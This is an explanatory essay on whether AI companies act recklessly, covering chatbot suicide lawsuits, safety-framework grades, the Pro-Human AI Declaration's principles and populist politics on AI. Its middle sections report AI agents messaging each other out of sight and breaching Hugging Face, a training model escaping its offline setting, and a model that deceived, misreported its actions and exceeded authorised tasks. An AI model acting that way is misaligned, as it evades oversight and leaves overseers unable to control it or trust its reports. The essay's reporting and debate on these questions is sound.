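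The suits also give little support to Aguirre's claim that AI has ruined lives "at a disturbing scale", though the claim may be true. In June 2026 The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* listed the eight cases that lawyers had described to the San Francisco court. Two involved minors, and the other three people who died were 23, 26 and 48. Nearly a third of American teenagers use chatbots every day, according to a Pew survey that Duffy cites. A few dozen tragedies among so many users can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of young people who harm themselves.

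The evidence that companies knew of the danger is better and has grown over time. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure does not show whether ChatGPT made these users worse, but after publishing it OpenAI could hardly call such conversations unforeseeable. By then the company had also introduced parental controls and stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, although Thubron notes that it relaxed some of its mental-health restrictions a month later.

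Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, after those changes. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If they can prove both this and that OpenAI knew its safeguards often failed, their case for recklessness would be stronger than Raine's. So far, only the family's account is public.

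In another case, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025 for discussing gun violence. The company closed the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later, according to the authorities, Van Rootselaar killed five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as well as two family members. Sam Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. The victims' lawyers say OpenAI's investigators wanted to do so and that the public relations side of the company overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called that claim false, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

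If the lawyers' account is right, this would be close to a clear case of recklessness, because OpenAI had a specific warning and refused to take an easy precaution for a bad reason. By the company's account, trained staff weighed a user's privacy against an uncertain threat and got it wrong. The court may order OpenAI to hand over its internal records, which should show which account is closer to the truth.

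### Safety promises

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, documents that describe which model abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do if it finds them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic attempt to grade how well they do this. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff used public documents and a survey of the companies to collect evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven outside reviewers then graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the final grades are averages of their judgments.

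| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

No company earned better than a D+ for "existential safety", which is how well a company has prepared for AI that might threaten human survival. Since December 2025, the overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen, and only Meta's has risen.

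The organisation that coordinated the Declaration also publishes these grades. One reviewer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, endorsed the Declaration, and another, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, so outsiders can't tell how the reviewers arrived at a C+. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

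The Index's most important finding doesn't depend on the grades, however, because anyone can check it against the companies' documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

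Most of the evidence concerns companies openly weakening their promises, not secretly breaking them. Russell went further, saying that companies now plan to release new systems even when it is "demonstrably unsafe to do so". The Index's findings don't quite support him, since a company that drops a pledge to pause may still decide to pause, but outsiders can no longer count on it. A promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient gives very little protection in the situation it was written for. The eight attorneys general also accuse OpenAI of failing to honour a pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. That would be a broken promise rather than a weakened one, but no court has ruled on it yet.

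### Moving faster than they think safe

If companies make their safety pledges conditional on competitors, competition affects how much risk they accept. Some of their own staff make stronger criticisms. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race with OpenAI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that he wrote "Neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs seemed "absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

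These are personal judgments, and other experts think the chance is far lower. But the charge of recklessness depends little on whether Hubinger's number is right, because senior people at the companies believe the risk is substantial and their chief executives have called for a slower pace. The companies largely concede that they know of the catastrophic risk, so the argument is about whether they have a good enough reason to continue.

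OpenAI had a warning before its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, breached Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in early July the company discovered that its agents were passing messages to one another, shut the operation down and removed their ability to exchange messages. The restriction did not fully work, and the breach followed within days.

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise what had happened until Hugging Face published its account.

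Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed there was no malicious intent, which answers an accusation of sabotage but not one of recklessness. OpenAI's reaction to the warning is a better defence, because a company that tries to fix a problem and wrongly thinks it has succeeded is usually negligent rather than reckless. The case against OpenAI would be much stronger if its staff doubted the fix and kept testing anyway. OpenAI (2026) said it had hired outside advisers to review the incident and was working with two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models behaved.

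Another incident followed on 20 September, when a model in training at OpenAI reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. A monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most powerful models until it had added precautions. Its monitoring had improved since July, but a fast system can do a lot in two and a half hours.

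Both incidents happened during development, before any customer had the models, so they are poor evidence for the movement's usual charge that companies *deploy* AI recklessly. They are much better evidence that an AI system can harm outsiders before its developer has released anything, a worry the slogan doesn't cover.

### Resisting rules

Company leaders have often asked for regulation in general but opposed particular laws. Two years after asking senators for a licensing agency, Altman told them that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The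 Index's reviewers found that the public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Industry money has also funded election campaigns against politicians who favour regulation.

This claim is true of several companies, though not equally of all. But opposing a bill isn't reckless in itself, since a bill can be badly drafted, and a company may sincerely think one national law would be better than fifty different state laws. Such opposition matters more alongside OpenAI's position in court that ChatGPT isn't a product. If product law doesn't cover chatbots and companies help to defeat the laws that would, then little governs chatbots except the companies' own policies. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that the only people examining safety systems are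 "the same people who make money from it".

### The companies' defence

The companies have done real safety work. The Index's reviewers credit OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework that commits it to third-party audits. Some companies also test whether their models can deceive their developers.

In September 2026 OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint adds that Jain described a trade-off, in which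 training a model to persist with difficult tasks had made it more likely to overstep.

OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is good evidence against the crudest version of the charge, since a company that cared only about speed would have released it. It is weaker evidence that the system as a whole is safe, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model could find new weaknesses and attack secure systems without step-by-step human help. The delay was also short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

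The changes AI companies have made to products for minors are evidence both for and against the charge of recklessness. Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for under-18s in the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI added parental controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). Both companies acted after parents had sued. Correcting a danger after learning of it is responsible, but how quickly these companies found safeguards suggests that they could have had them earlier.

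Another defence is that delay also harms people. If AI helps scientists find treatments sooner, people will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. This is a serious argument for AI in medicine, though nobody has a reliable figure for the harm delay would cause. It is a much weaker defence of a chatbot that talks to a teenager at night. Charbel Habib, Mathias's father, told reporters that he expected AI to help cure cancer, and then asked, "so what is the purpose of it engaging with children?" One possible answer is that some lonely teenagers will tell a chatbot what they would tell nobody else, and a bot that refuses to discuss it may leave them with no one to talk to. The companies would need to show that their products help such teenagers more often than they hurt them, which they haven't done.

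The companies' most important argument is that a careful company that slows down only lets a careless one take the lead. The grades give this some support, since Anthropic's overall score is 2.66 out of 4.3 and xAI's is 0.65. If the gap in care is really that large, it matters which company is ahead.

The argument that a careful company should keep racing depends on what would happen if it stopped. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe this decade is 10 per cent with every company racing. If the most careful company dropped out and its engineers and customers went to a careless rival, the chance might rise to 11 per cent, and the company would be right to stay. If its departure took money and pressure out of the race, the chance might fall to 9 per cent, and staying would add to the danger. Nobody knows which is closer to reality, and people who work at a company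 have strong incentives to believe the first. Now suppose that a law slowed every company at once and the chance fell to 3 per cent. No careless rival would gain, so the argument for racing would disappear.

The defence that a company can't slow down alone therefore works only if the company wants binding rules for everyone, itself included. If it thinks the risk is substantial but works to defeat reasonable laws that would slow its rivals too, it has given up that justification and can fairly be called reckless. Anthropic's record on legislation makes its defence more credible than OpenAI's, though Coxon, who knew the company from inside, was not persuaded. The defence also can't excuse risks that have nothing to do with being first, such as the one OpenAI took when it kept a warning about Van Rootselaar from the police.

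## The Pro-Human AI Declaration

No American law slows every AI company at once. The Future of Life Institute set out to find people who wanted such rules and help them write down what they agreed on.

### How they wrote it

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, spent months talking to possible allies, including Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers. The organisers held a trial meeting in Manhattan and several drafting workshops. Then, from 26 to 28 January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott in New Orleans. They followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who was there. According to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room.

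The organisers invited no one from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen this was deliberate, because she had seen corporate interests dominate other events through their size and money. The institute had done the opposite in 2017, when Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the principles from its Asilomar conference. Leaving the companies out made the Declaration more credible as a statement by civil society, but it also meant the engineers who run the largest AI systems were not there to explain what a given rule would involve.

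The event's web page, which carries a draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, lists people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and PauseAI's American branch. Many of the roughly 100 people listed came from AI safety organisations, including about a dozen from the Future of Life Institute itself and others from the Center for AI Safety and similar groups.

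*Keep the Future Human*, Richardson's account for the G20 Interfaith Forum, describes how Anthony Aguirre opened the meeting by contrasting AI as a tool with a "race to replace" people, and asked participants to leave with a declaration. They discussed whether AI would spread wealth and power, what it would do to human dignity, and whether people would keep their freedom and privacy. Some compared the big online platforms to feudal manors. Participants also wanted stronger unions and a revival of manufacturing, but neither appears in the declaration's principles.

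According to Nguyen, even the least popular principle won the approval of 94 per cent of attendees, or all but about five people in a room of 90. The institute chose the guests, and the figure covers only principles that reached the final text, which makes it less impressive. Joe Allen of Humans First told Nguyen he was surprised by how quickly people agreed, but in NBC News' *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026) he called the result "the product of painstaking consensus". Both can be true if most of the bargaining took place at the workshops. Weingarten helped with the drafting but did not go to New Orleans, and Hardin wrote that the coalition gathered there to ratify the text.

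Only the institute signed the preamble, which warns of a race to replace humans. The other signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, so they can sign in good faith even if they dislike some of the wording.

### The 33 principles

The published declaration has 33 principles, though an AFP news agency report printed in Dawn gave the number as 34. The draft on the event's page includes the principle on honesty about capabilities twice, which may explain the difference.

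| Theme | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | People choose what to delegate; meaningful human control; a conditional ban on superintelligence; off-switches; no systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown; independent review of highly autonomous systems; honesty about capabilities |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No monopolies; shared prosperity; no bailouts or exemptions from oversight; AI that solves real problems; democratic support for major changes; no irreversible loss of options |
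| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Family, friendship and faith; two principles on children; safety tests for chatbots; labels on AI content; AI that identifies itself; no addictive design |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; trustworthiness; freedom of speech and religion; rights over personal data; psychological privacy; no weakening of users' own abilities |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | No hiding behind AI to escape liability; liability for developers; criminal penalties for executives; independent standards; no undue company influence on rules; traceable failures; professional duties for AI in medicine, law, finance and therapy |

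Some of the declaration's demands are close to being laws already. A legislature could require labels on AI-generated images, or order companies to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts before release, as the declaration proposes by analogy with drugs. Officials would still have to choose the tests and the pass mark. Other demands could not be enforced, such as the call for AI development to prioritise "solving real problems and creating authentic value".

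Several principles are harder to apply than they look. A company can delete a person's records from its files fairly easily, but removing that person's influence from a trained model is much harder unless the company retrains it. Principles can also conflict. An AI system working as a therapist would have to report danger as a human therapist must, which Mathias Habib's parents say ChatGPT failed to do. Reporting danger would require using data about the user's mental state, and the principle on psychological privacy forbids AI to "exploit" such data. The drafters presumably meant manipulation rather than rescue, but they didn't define "exploit".

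### Human control and the off-switch

The central principle is that people should have "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override" AI systems. Engineers have fairly clear ways to let people guide and override a system. They can limit what it may do without approval, record its actions, and make sure the person in charge has time to step in. Understanding is harder to provide, because nobody can fully trace why a large neural network gives a particular answer. A strict reading of the principle would outlaw almost every leading model, while a loose one that only requires users to know roughly what a system will do would allow almost all of them.

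*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay published ten months before the New Orleans meeting, offers a way to meet a fairly strict version. It proposes combining several AI components with ordinary software, so that people can monitor how the parts work together and no single part comes close to general human ability. Engineers could build such a system, but the design would rule out the single, very general model that the leading companies are trying to make.

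Others outside this coalition face the same difficulty. The question of how to define meaningful human control came up repeatedly at a 2026 gathering of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*.

In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute published *A Better Path*, a framework meant to answer questions the Declaration had left open, including what control requires technically and how liability should work. Donline (2026), a British computer consultancy that signed the Declaration, reposted the announcement. *A Better Path* proposes giving companies a financial reason to build controllable tools instead of autonomous agents, making oversight stricter as systems become more capable, and limiting computing power to prevent superintelligence. These proposals are the institute's own and were not part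 of what signatories endorsed in March.

The off-switch principle applies only to "powerful" AI systems, which must have mechanisms that let human operators "promptly shut them down". If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the operators can stop the programs. If it can also rent other computers, hold passwords or start copies of itself, they must also be able to find the copies and cancel the passwords, and they need to practise doing so. Legislators would have to set a time limit for "promptly". OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop its runaway training run in September, which may be quick for a company but slow for a hospital whose records are under attack.

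The Declaration gives the off-switch to "human operators", who will normally be the company's employees, so a firm could comply fully while a regulator or a union had no say in its use. Another principle gives independent overseers power to prohibit and override, but only for highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious", and companies will tend to judge their own systems obviously controllable. The Declaration also doesn't mention open-weight models, which no operator can recall once they spread.

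A related principle forbids systems that "autonomously self-improve". Aguirre told the meeting that models such as Claude could already write and improve their own code, so the rule's effect depends on what "autonomously" means. The rule would change very little if one engineer's approval at the end is enough to stop the process counting as autonomous, but it would slow AI research a great deal if people must understand each change before approving it.

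### The conditional ban on superintelligence

The Declaration's most far-reaching demand is a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The wording closely follows the institute's October 2025 statement.

To write this into law, legislators would first have to define superintelligence, which the institute has defined in two different ways. They would also have to decide when research becomes development. A workable law would probably need a proxy, such as the amount of computing power in a training run, which inspectors can measure in advance, unlike intelligence.

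The Pro-Human AI Declaration doesn't specify who judges whether scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely. If a survey found that 70 per cent of AI researchers thought it could, that would be a clear majority, but few people would board an aircraft that three in ten engineers thought unsafe. It also matters which scientists count. Many of the leading experts work for the companies that want to build superintelligence, and another principle forbids those companies undue influence over the rules. Counting their employees would give the companies a say in the decision, but excluding them would discard much of the relevant knowledge.

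"Strong public buy-in" could mean an act of Congress, a referendum or a run of good opinion polls. The Pro-Human AI Declaration doesn't specify which country's public it means, although a superintelligence built in California would also affect people in Nairobi. It also doesn't specify what should happen if the public changed its mind after construction began.

One answer is to give the decision to an agency. *A Roadmap for AI, If Anyone Will Listen* (2026) reports that Tegmark likes to compare AI with medicines, which companies can't sell until the US Food and Drug Administration is satisfied they are safe. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a progressive congressman from Texas, want to halt AI capable of "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" until Congress creates a new agency to police the technology, though they had released no details by mid-September, according to Rozen's *US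 Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026).

The comparison with medicines fails on testing. A drug company can try a new drug on a few dozen volunteers before it asks for approval, but nobody can test a superintelligence without building one, which the ban forbids. Scientists would have to reach their consensus from theory and experiments on weaker systems. Critics can reasonably say that this makes the ban permanent in practice. Supporters can answer that nobody should build something so dangerous if nobody can show that it is safe.

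The ban holds until both conditions are met, so disagreement among scientists prolongs it, and the burden of proof falls on the people who want to build. This makes the commitment much firmer than the vague conditions suggest. But the vagueness helps explain how PauseAI and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman could both sign, since people can support the ban whether they think the conditions will never be met or expect to meet them within a few years.

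It is also less than Aguirre had asked for. In the subtitle of his essay, he called for closing the gates to artificial general intelligence as well as superintelligence, but the Declaration doesn't mention general intelligence.

### Monopolies and democratic authority

The declaration's principle against AI monopolies says only that those that "concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship" "must be avoided". To enforce it, a competition authority would need to know which market to measure, how large a share is too large, and whether to block mergers, break up companies or force them to share computing power. Seven or eight large companies that lobbied together would not be a monopoly under any ordinary definition, so the principle, read literally, would leave most of the power that worries populists untouched.

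Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people to have more control over their data, signed the Declaration with a reservation. In a note on the page with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), it supports the Declaration's vision but warns that the provisions on liability and on "mechanisms for ensuring competitive AI ecosystems" will need elaboration before they can become policy. The Declaration contains no mechanisms for ensuring competition.

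A more ambitious principle calls for democratic support before AI transforms how people work, live together or govern themselves, and rejects "unilateral corporate or government decree". This is hard to apply to office automation, because thousands of employers each buy some software and no single purchase is a major transition. Legislators would have to choose a trigger, such as the number of jobs an employer plans to cut, and then decide whether a works council, a union, a city or a parliament must consent.

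The principle could also cause disagreement within the coalition. Steve Bannon has wanted Trump to use executive power to restrain the AI companies. Bannon could argue that such an order has democratic support because voters elected the president, but many of his fellow signatories would call it a government decree.

### Personhood and prison

Legal personhood lets an entity, such as a company, own property, make contracts and sue. The Pro-Human AI Declaration would deny it to AI systems, partly so that a company can't blame a machine for harm that its own staff caused. This is among the easiest of the declaration's principles to enact, and Idaho and Utah have already passed laws of this kind. Enforcement would need some care, because an AI system could control a company and, through it, do most of what the law was meant to prevent.

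The second half of the principle, that developers should not design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood", is much stranger. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness, the capacity to suffer or something else would make a machine deserve rights, and engineers have no test for any of these. Developers could avoid making systems that imitate feelings, but that would only prevent the appearance of personhood. If someone built a machine that deserved personhood, the first half of the principle would still deny it that status.

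The declaration also calls for criminal penalties for executives "responsible for prohibited child-targeted systems or ones causing catastrophic harm". The first offence depends on another law that lists the prohibited systems. For both, legislators would have to decide what an executive must have known to be guilty. They could require recklessness, which prosecutors often struggle to prove inside a large company. They could instead follow American food and drug law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, holding that prosecutors need only show he had the authority to prevent the violation and did not. A similar rule would get executives' attention, but it could also punish an executive whose subordinates had failed them.

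Punishment after a catastrophe can't deter an executive who expects either success or a disaster so large that no court survives it. A law could also make it a crime to skip required tests or disable an off-switch, just as drunk driving is a crime even when no one is hurt. The Declaration's wording doesn't go that far, since it covers only systems "causing" catastrophic harm.

### What they left out

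The declaration's omissions closely match the coalition's internal disagreements. No published account shows that the organisers dropped a demand to win a particular signature, but it's easy to see whose support each demand would have lost.

The Declaration doesn't mention **data centres**, although they had provoked the most local anger. The same month it came out, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, proposed to halt construction of AI data centres until Congress protects workers, consumers and the environment. More than 100 communities had already enacted their own moratoriums, according to the Future of Life Institute's *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*, which reported the bill and the Declaration separately. Some conservatives who want safer chatbots may still welcome new data centres in their states.

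The declaration also leaves out **taxation**. Its principle on shared prosperity says the benefits of AI "should be shared broadly" but doesn't mention a tax on AI companies, a public stake in them or a guaranteed income. Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, would probably have disagreed over any of these.

The Declaration's most serious omission is China, because the standard objection to its whole programme is that China would pull ahead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that the United States "cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us", according to NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026). The Declaration does not answer this objection, and it mentions neither China nor treaties, so its ban on superintelligence could apply to one country or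 to all of them. Sanders wants an agreement with Beijing and Bannon wants to cut China off, so endorsing either position would have lost the other man's support.

Copyright and workers' rights appear only in the statement that the AFL-CIO Tech Institute attached to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The statement calls for stronger collective bargaining, protection for intellectual property, limits on harmful uses of AI at work and a voice for workers in AI research. The declaration's principles protect personal data but not a novelist's books or an actor's recorded voice.

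Allen told Nguyen that the people in New Orleans agreed quickly that AI alone should not control lethal weapons. Yet the declaration's principles ban AI control only of weapons of mass destruction, so only the general demand for human control covers a drone that picks its own human targets.

### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

More than 40 organisations backed the Declaration at its launch. By early December 2026 the website listed totals of 908 individuals and 313 organisations. The individuals include the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whose work on automation and wages is directly relevant to the concerns about jobs in the Declaration. The count of organisations is much less informative, because a list on the site includes a travel agency, a river club and a maker of guitar pickups alongside the American Federation of Teachers, and several names appear twice. Heritage,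 the ACLU and the Latter-day Saints are not on that list, although people from all three appear on the New Orleans page.

Even the large names need checking. *The Verge*, which published Nguyen's article, first reported that the AFL-CIO had signed, based on information from the institute. It later corrected the report to say that the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The difference matters because the AFL-CIO represents dozens of unions, some of whose members build data centres. But its president, Liz Shuler, was due to speak at the September assembly, so the federation was hardly hostile.

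Ekō, a campaigning group that says it has 23 million members, is collecting signatures from the public and wants a million before it goes to policymakers and company executives. Its petition is less measured than the Declaration. It attacks "Billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" and complains about energy and healthcare bills, which the principles don't cover. People who sign *Pro Human Declaration*, another version of the petition, endorse the five themes by name, not the 33 principles. A million signatures would be much stronger evidence of anger at the companies than of support for any one rule.

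### What a declaration can do

The Declaration is not binding, and its value lies mostly in what signatories learn about one another. A Republican congressman may worry about AI in private and assume that saying so would make him look like a Democrat. Once Bannon and Glenn Beck have signed in public, he knows that other conservatives share the worry, and they know that he knows. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could have pressed lawmakers about child safety on its own, but that lawmakers get more nervous when unions, churches and some of their own allies arrive together.

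There is some evidence that this works. More than 650 people came to the September assembly, which the Future of Life Institute describes as building on the Declaration. Chip Roy, a very conservative Texas Republican, called there for an approach that puts "humans first" and said free-enterprise friends in his party had "scolded" him for raising such questions, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026). Casar, a Democrat, had just asked the same audience for a "pro-human approach". But the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown that weekend, and many politicians would have been talking about AI without the Declaration.

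The shared "pro-human" label has also drawn objections. *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence* argues that the most pro-human societies have been those that adopted new tools and governed them wisely, as with the printing press, electricity and antibiotics. Much of the Declaration is compatible with that argument, since its preamble praises AI tools that "amplify" human potential. The main disagreement is over superintelligence, and whether anyone could govern it once it was built. The label is politically useful to one side, but it isn't evidence that the other side is wrong.

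The Declaration also does not rank its demands. If a senator offered criminal penalties in exchange for dropping the superintelligence ban, the signatories would split, and they would have no agreed basis for deciding whether to accept. Allen also doubted that a document could create a movement by itself. He told Nguyen that statements like this might inspire one, but "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement".

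## The populist right and the populist left

Populists on the right and left had different explanations of what was wrong with AI before the New Orleans meeting. Conservatives such as Bannon and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, mostly blame an elite that holds ordinary human life in contempt. Progressives such as Sanders mostly blame billionaires who want to get richer by replacing workers. When both groups began to worry about superintelligence, they fitted it into the explanations they already had.

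### The right against transhumanism

Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to overcome natural human limits, including death. Joe Allen, who covered the subject for Bannon's *War Room* podcast, defined it to TheBlaze as a quest to use science "to go beyond the human". Transhumanism gives religious conservatives a non-economic reason to object to AI. If God made people as they are, trying to build something better is close to blasphemy.

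Hawley made this case at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. Speakers at earlier conferences had discussed technology mainly in terms of censorship, economic concentration and culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). Hawley told the audience that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", according to his office's *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025). He said that overcoming common human limits "means replacing common people", according to Adams's *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People* (2025). UnHerd (2025) reported that he predicted a new caste system, in which truckers and cashiers lose their work while "tech barons" gain more power than ever. He ended by arguing that because there is only one God, Americans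 allow no class of men to rule over them.

Some industry leaders do talk about going beyond human limits. Musk has presented Neuralink, his company that implants computer chips in people's brains, as a way for people to keep up with AI. But a supermarket that replaces its cashiers with machines does so to cut costs, so Hawley's diagnosis explains the ambitions of a few founders much better than it explains the job losses he warns about.

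His remedies rely heavily on the courts. TheBlaze quotes him as wanting to give people property rights in their data, make companies liable for using it, and repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. He also wants technical standards that stop chatbots from harming children, and perhaps age checks. Lawsuits would give some families a better chance against chatbot makers, but they would do very little for truck drivers, who can't sue an employer for buying self-driving trucks.

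Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, talks more about families. In December 2025 he promoted a state bill that would let parents read their children's conversations with chatbots, limit when children use them, and be warned about worrying behaviour, according to ClickOrlando (2025). Megan Garcia, who had sued Character.AI over her son's death, spoke after him. By March the bill had stalled, but DeSantis still insisted on "a way to pull the plug" and said that technology should not supplant people, WUSF (2026) reported. Letting parents read the conversations would protect some children but hurt others, such as teenagers who are afraid of their parents and may have nowhere else to ask for advice.

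Bannon's main theme is sovereignty. In *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, he told Chung and Steele that populism is "the manifestation of the sovereign will of the people". He traced its revival to the financial crisis of 2008, when the government rescued Goldman Sachs, his former employer, while his father sold the AT&T shares he had held for decades. People who remember 2008 that way are likely to distrust an AI industry that wants to make enormous bets with other people's livelihoods.

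Many of the people Bannon blames are Trump's own supporters. In January 2025, after a quarrel over visas for skilled foreign workers, Bannon vowed to drive Musk, the largest donor to Trump's campaign, out of the White House. Blaming donors and advisers lets Bannon oppose Trump's AI policy while staying loyal to Trump.

Allen is better at giving conservatives a reason to act. In a debate described in Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*, he called the data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" who had already broken out and invaded other companies, apparently referring to incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face. Listeners who have never read about AI safety know how Allen wants them to feel, but the phrase would repel most of the people who go to hear Sanders.

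### The left against the oligarchs

In a Senate speech on 25 February 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026), Sanders asked who was pushing AI, who would benefit and who would get hurt. He answered that the richest people in the country were investing in it to increase their wealth and power, and he mostly quoted them as evidence. Musk had said that AI and robots would replace all jobs, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called AI a general substitute for human labour. Sanders also said that work gives people purpose and connects them with one another. Hawley would agree, and on that view a public income could not fully make up for losing a job.

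Sanders's numbers are much weaker. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he cited a report he released through his Senate committee, which found that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, including those of 89 per cent of fast-food workers. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, points out that Sanders's staff got the estimate by asking ChatGPT to analyse federal job descriptions. Muldowney (2025), in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, adds that they spoke to no workers who faced replacement, but supports some of the report's proposals, such as a 32-hour week and a tax on robots. The figure deserves very little weight, because a chatbot's opinion of which jobs a machine could do is not a forecast of what employers will do.

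In November 2025 Sanders called for breaking up OpenAI and similar companies, according to Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025). He said he meant making the technology benefit ordinary people, which isn't what competition lawyers mean by a break-up. The New Republic reports that by September 2026 he was promoting a sovereign wealth fund that would distribute the AI companies' wealth and give the public a role in managing them.

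Public ownership addresses the complaint about billionaires, but it's awkward for anyone who also wants to slow AI down. Voters who received a dividend from AI companies would lose money whenever the government restrained those companies, much as Norwegians have a financial reason to hesitate before giving up oil.

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined Sanders in proposing the data centre moratorium, which he defends as a way to give democracy "a chance to catch up". At a House hearing in November 2025, she warned that the AI boom might be a bubble on the scale of 2008 and opposed any bailout. Bannon gives a similar account of 2008, so the Declaration's principle against bailouts is one of the few economic demands that both sides can make for the same reason.

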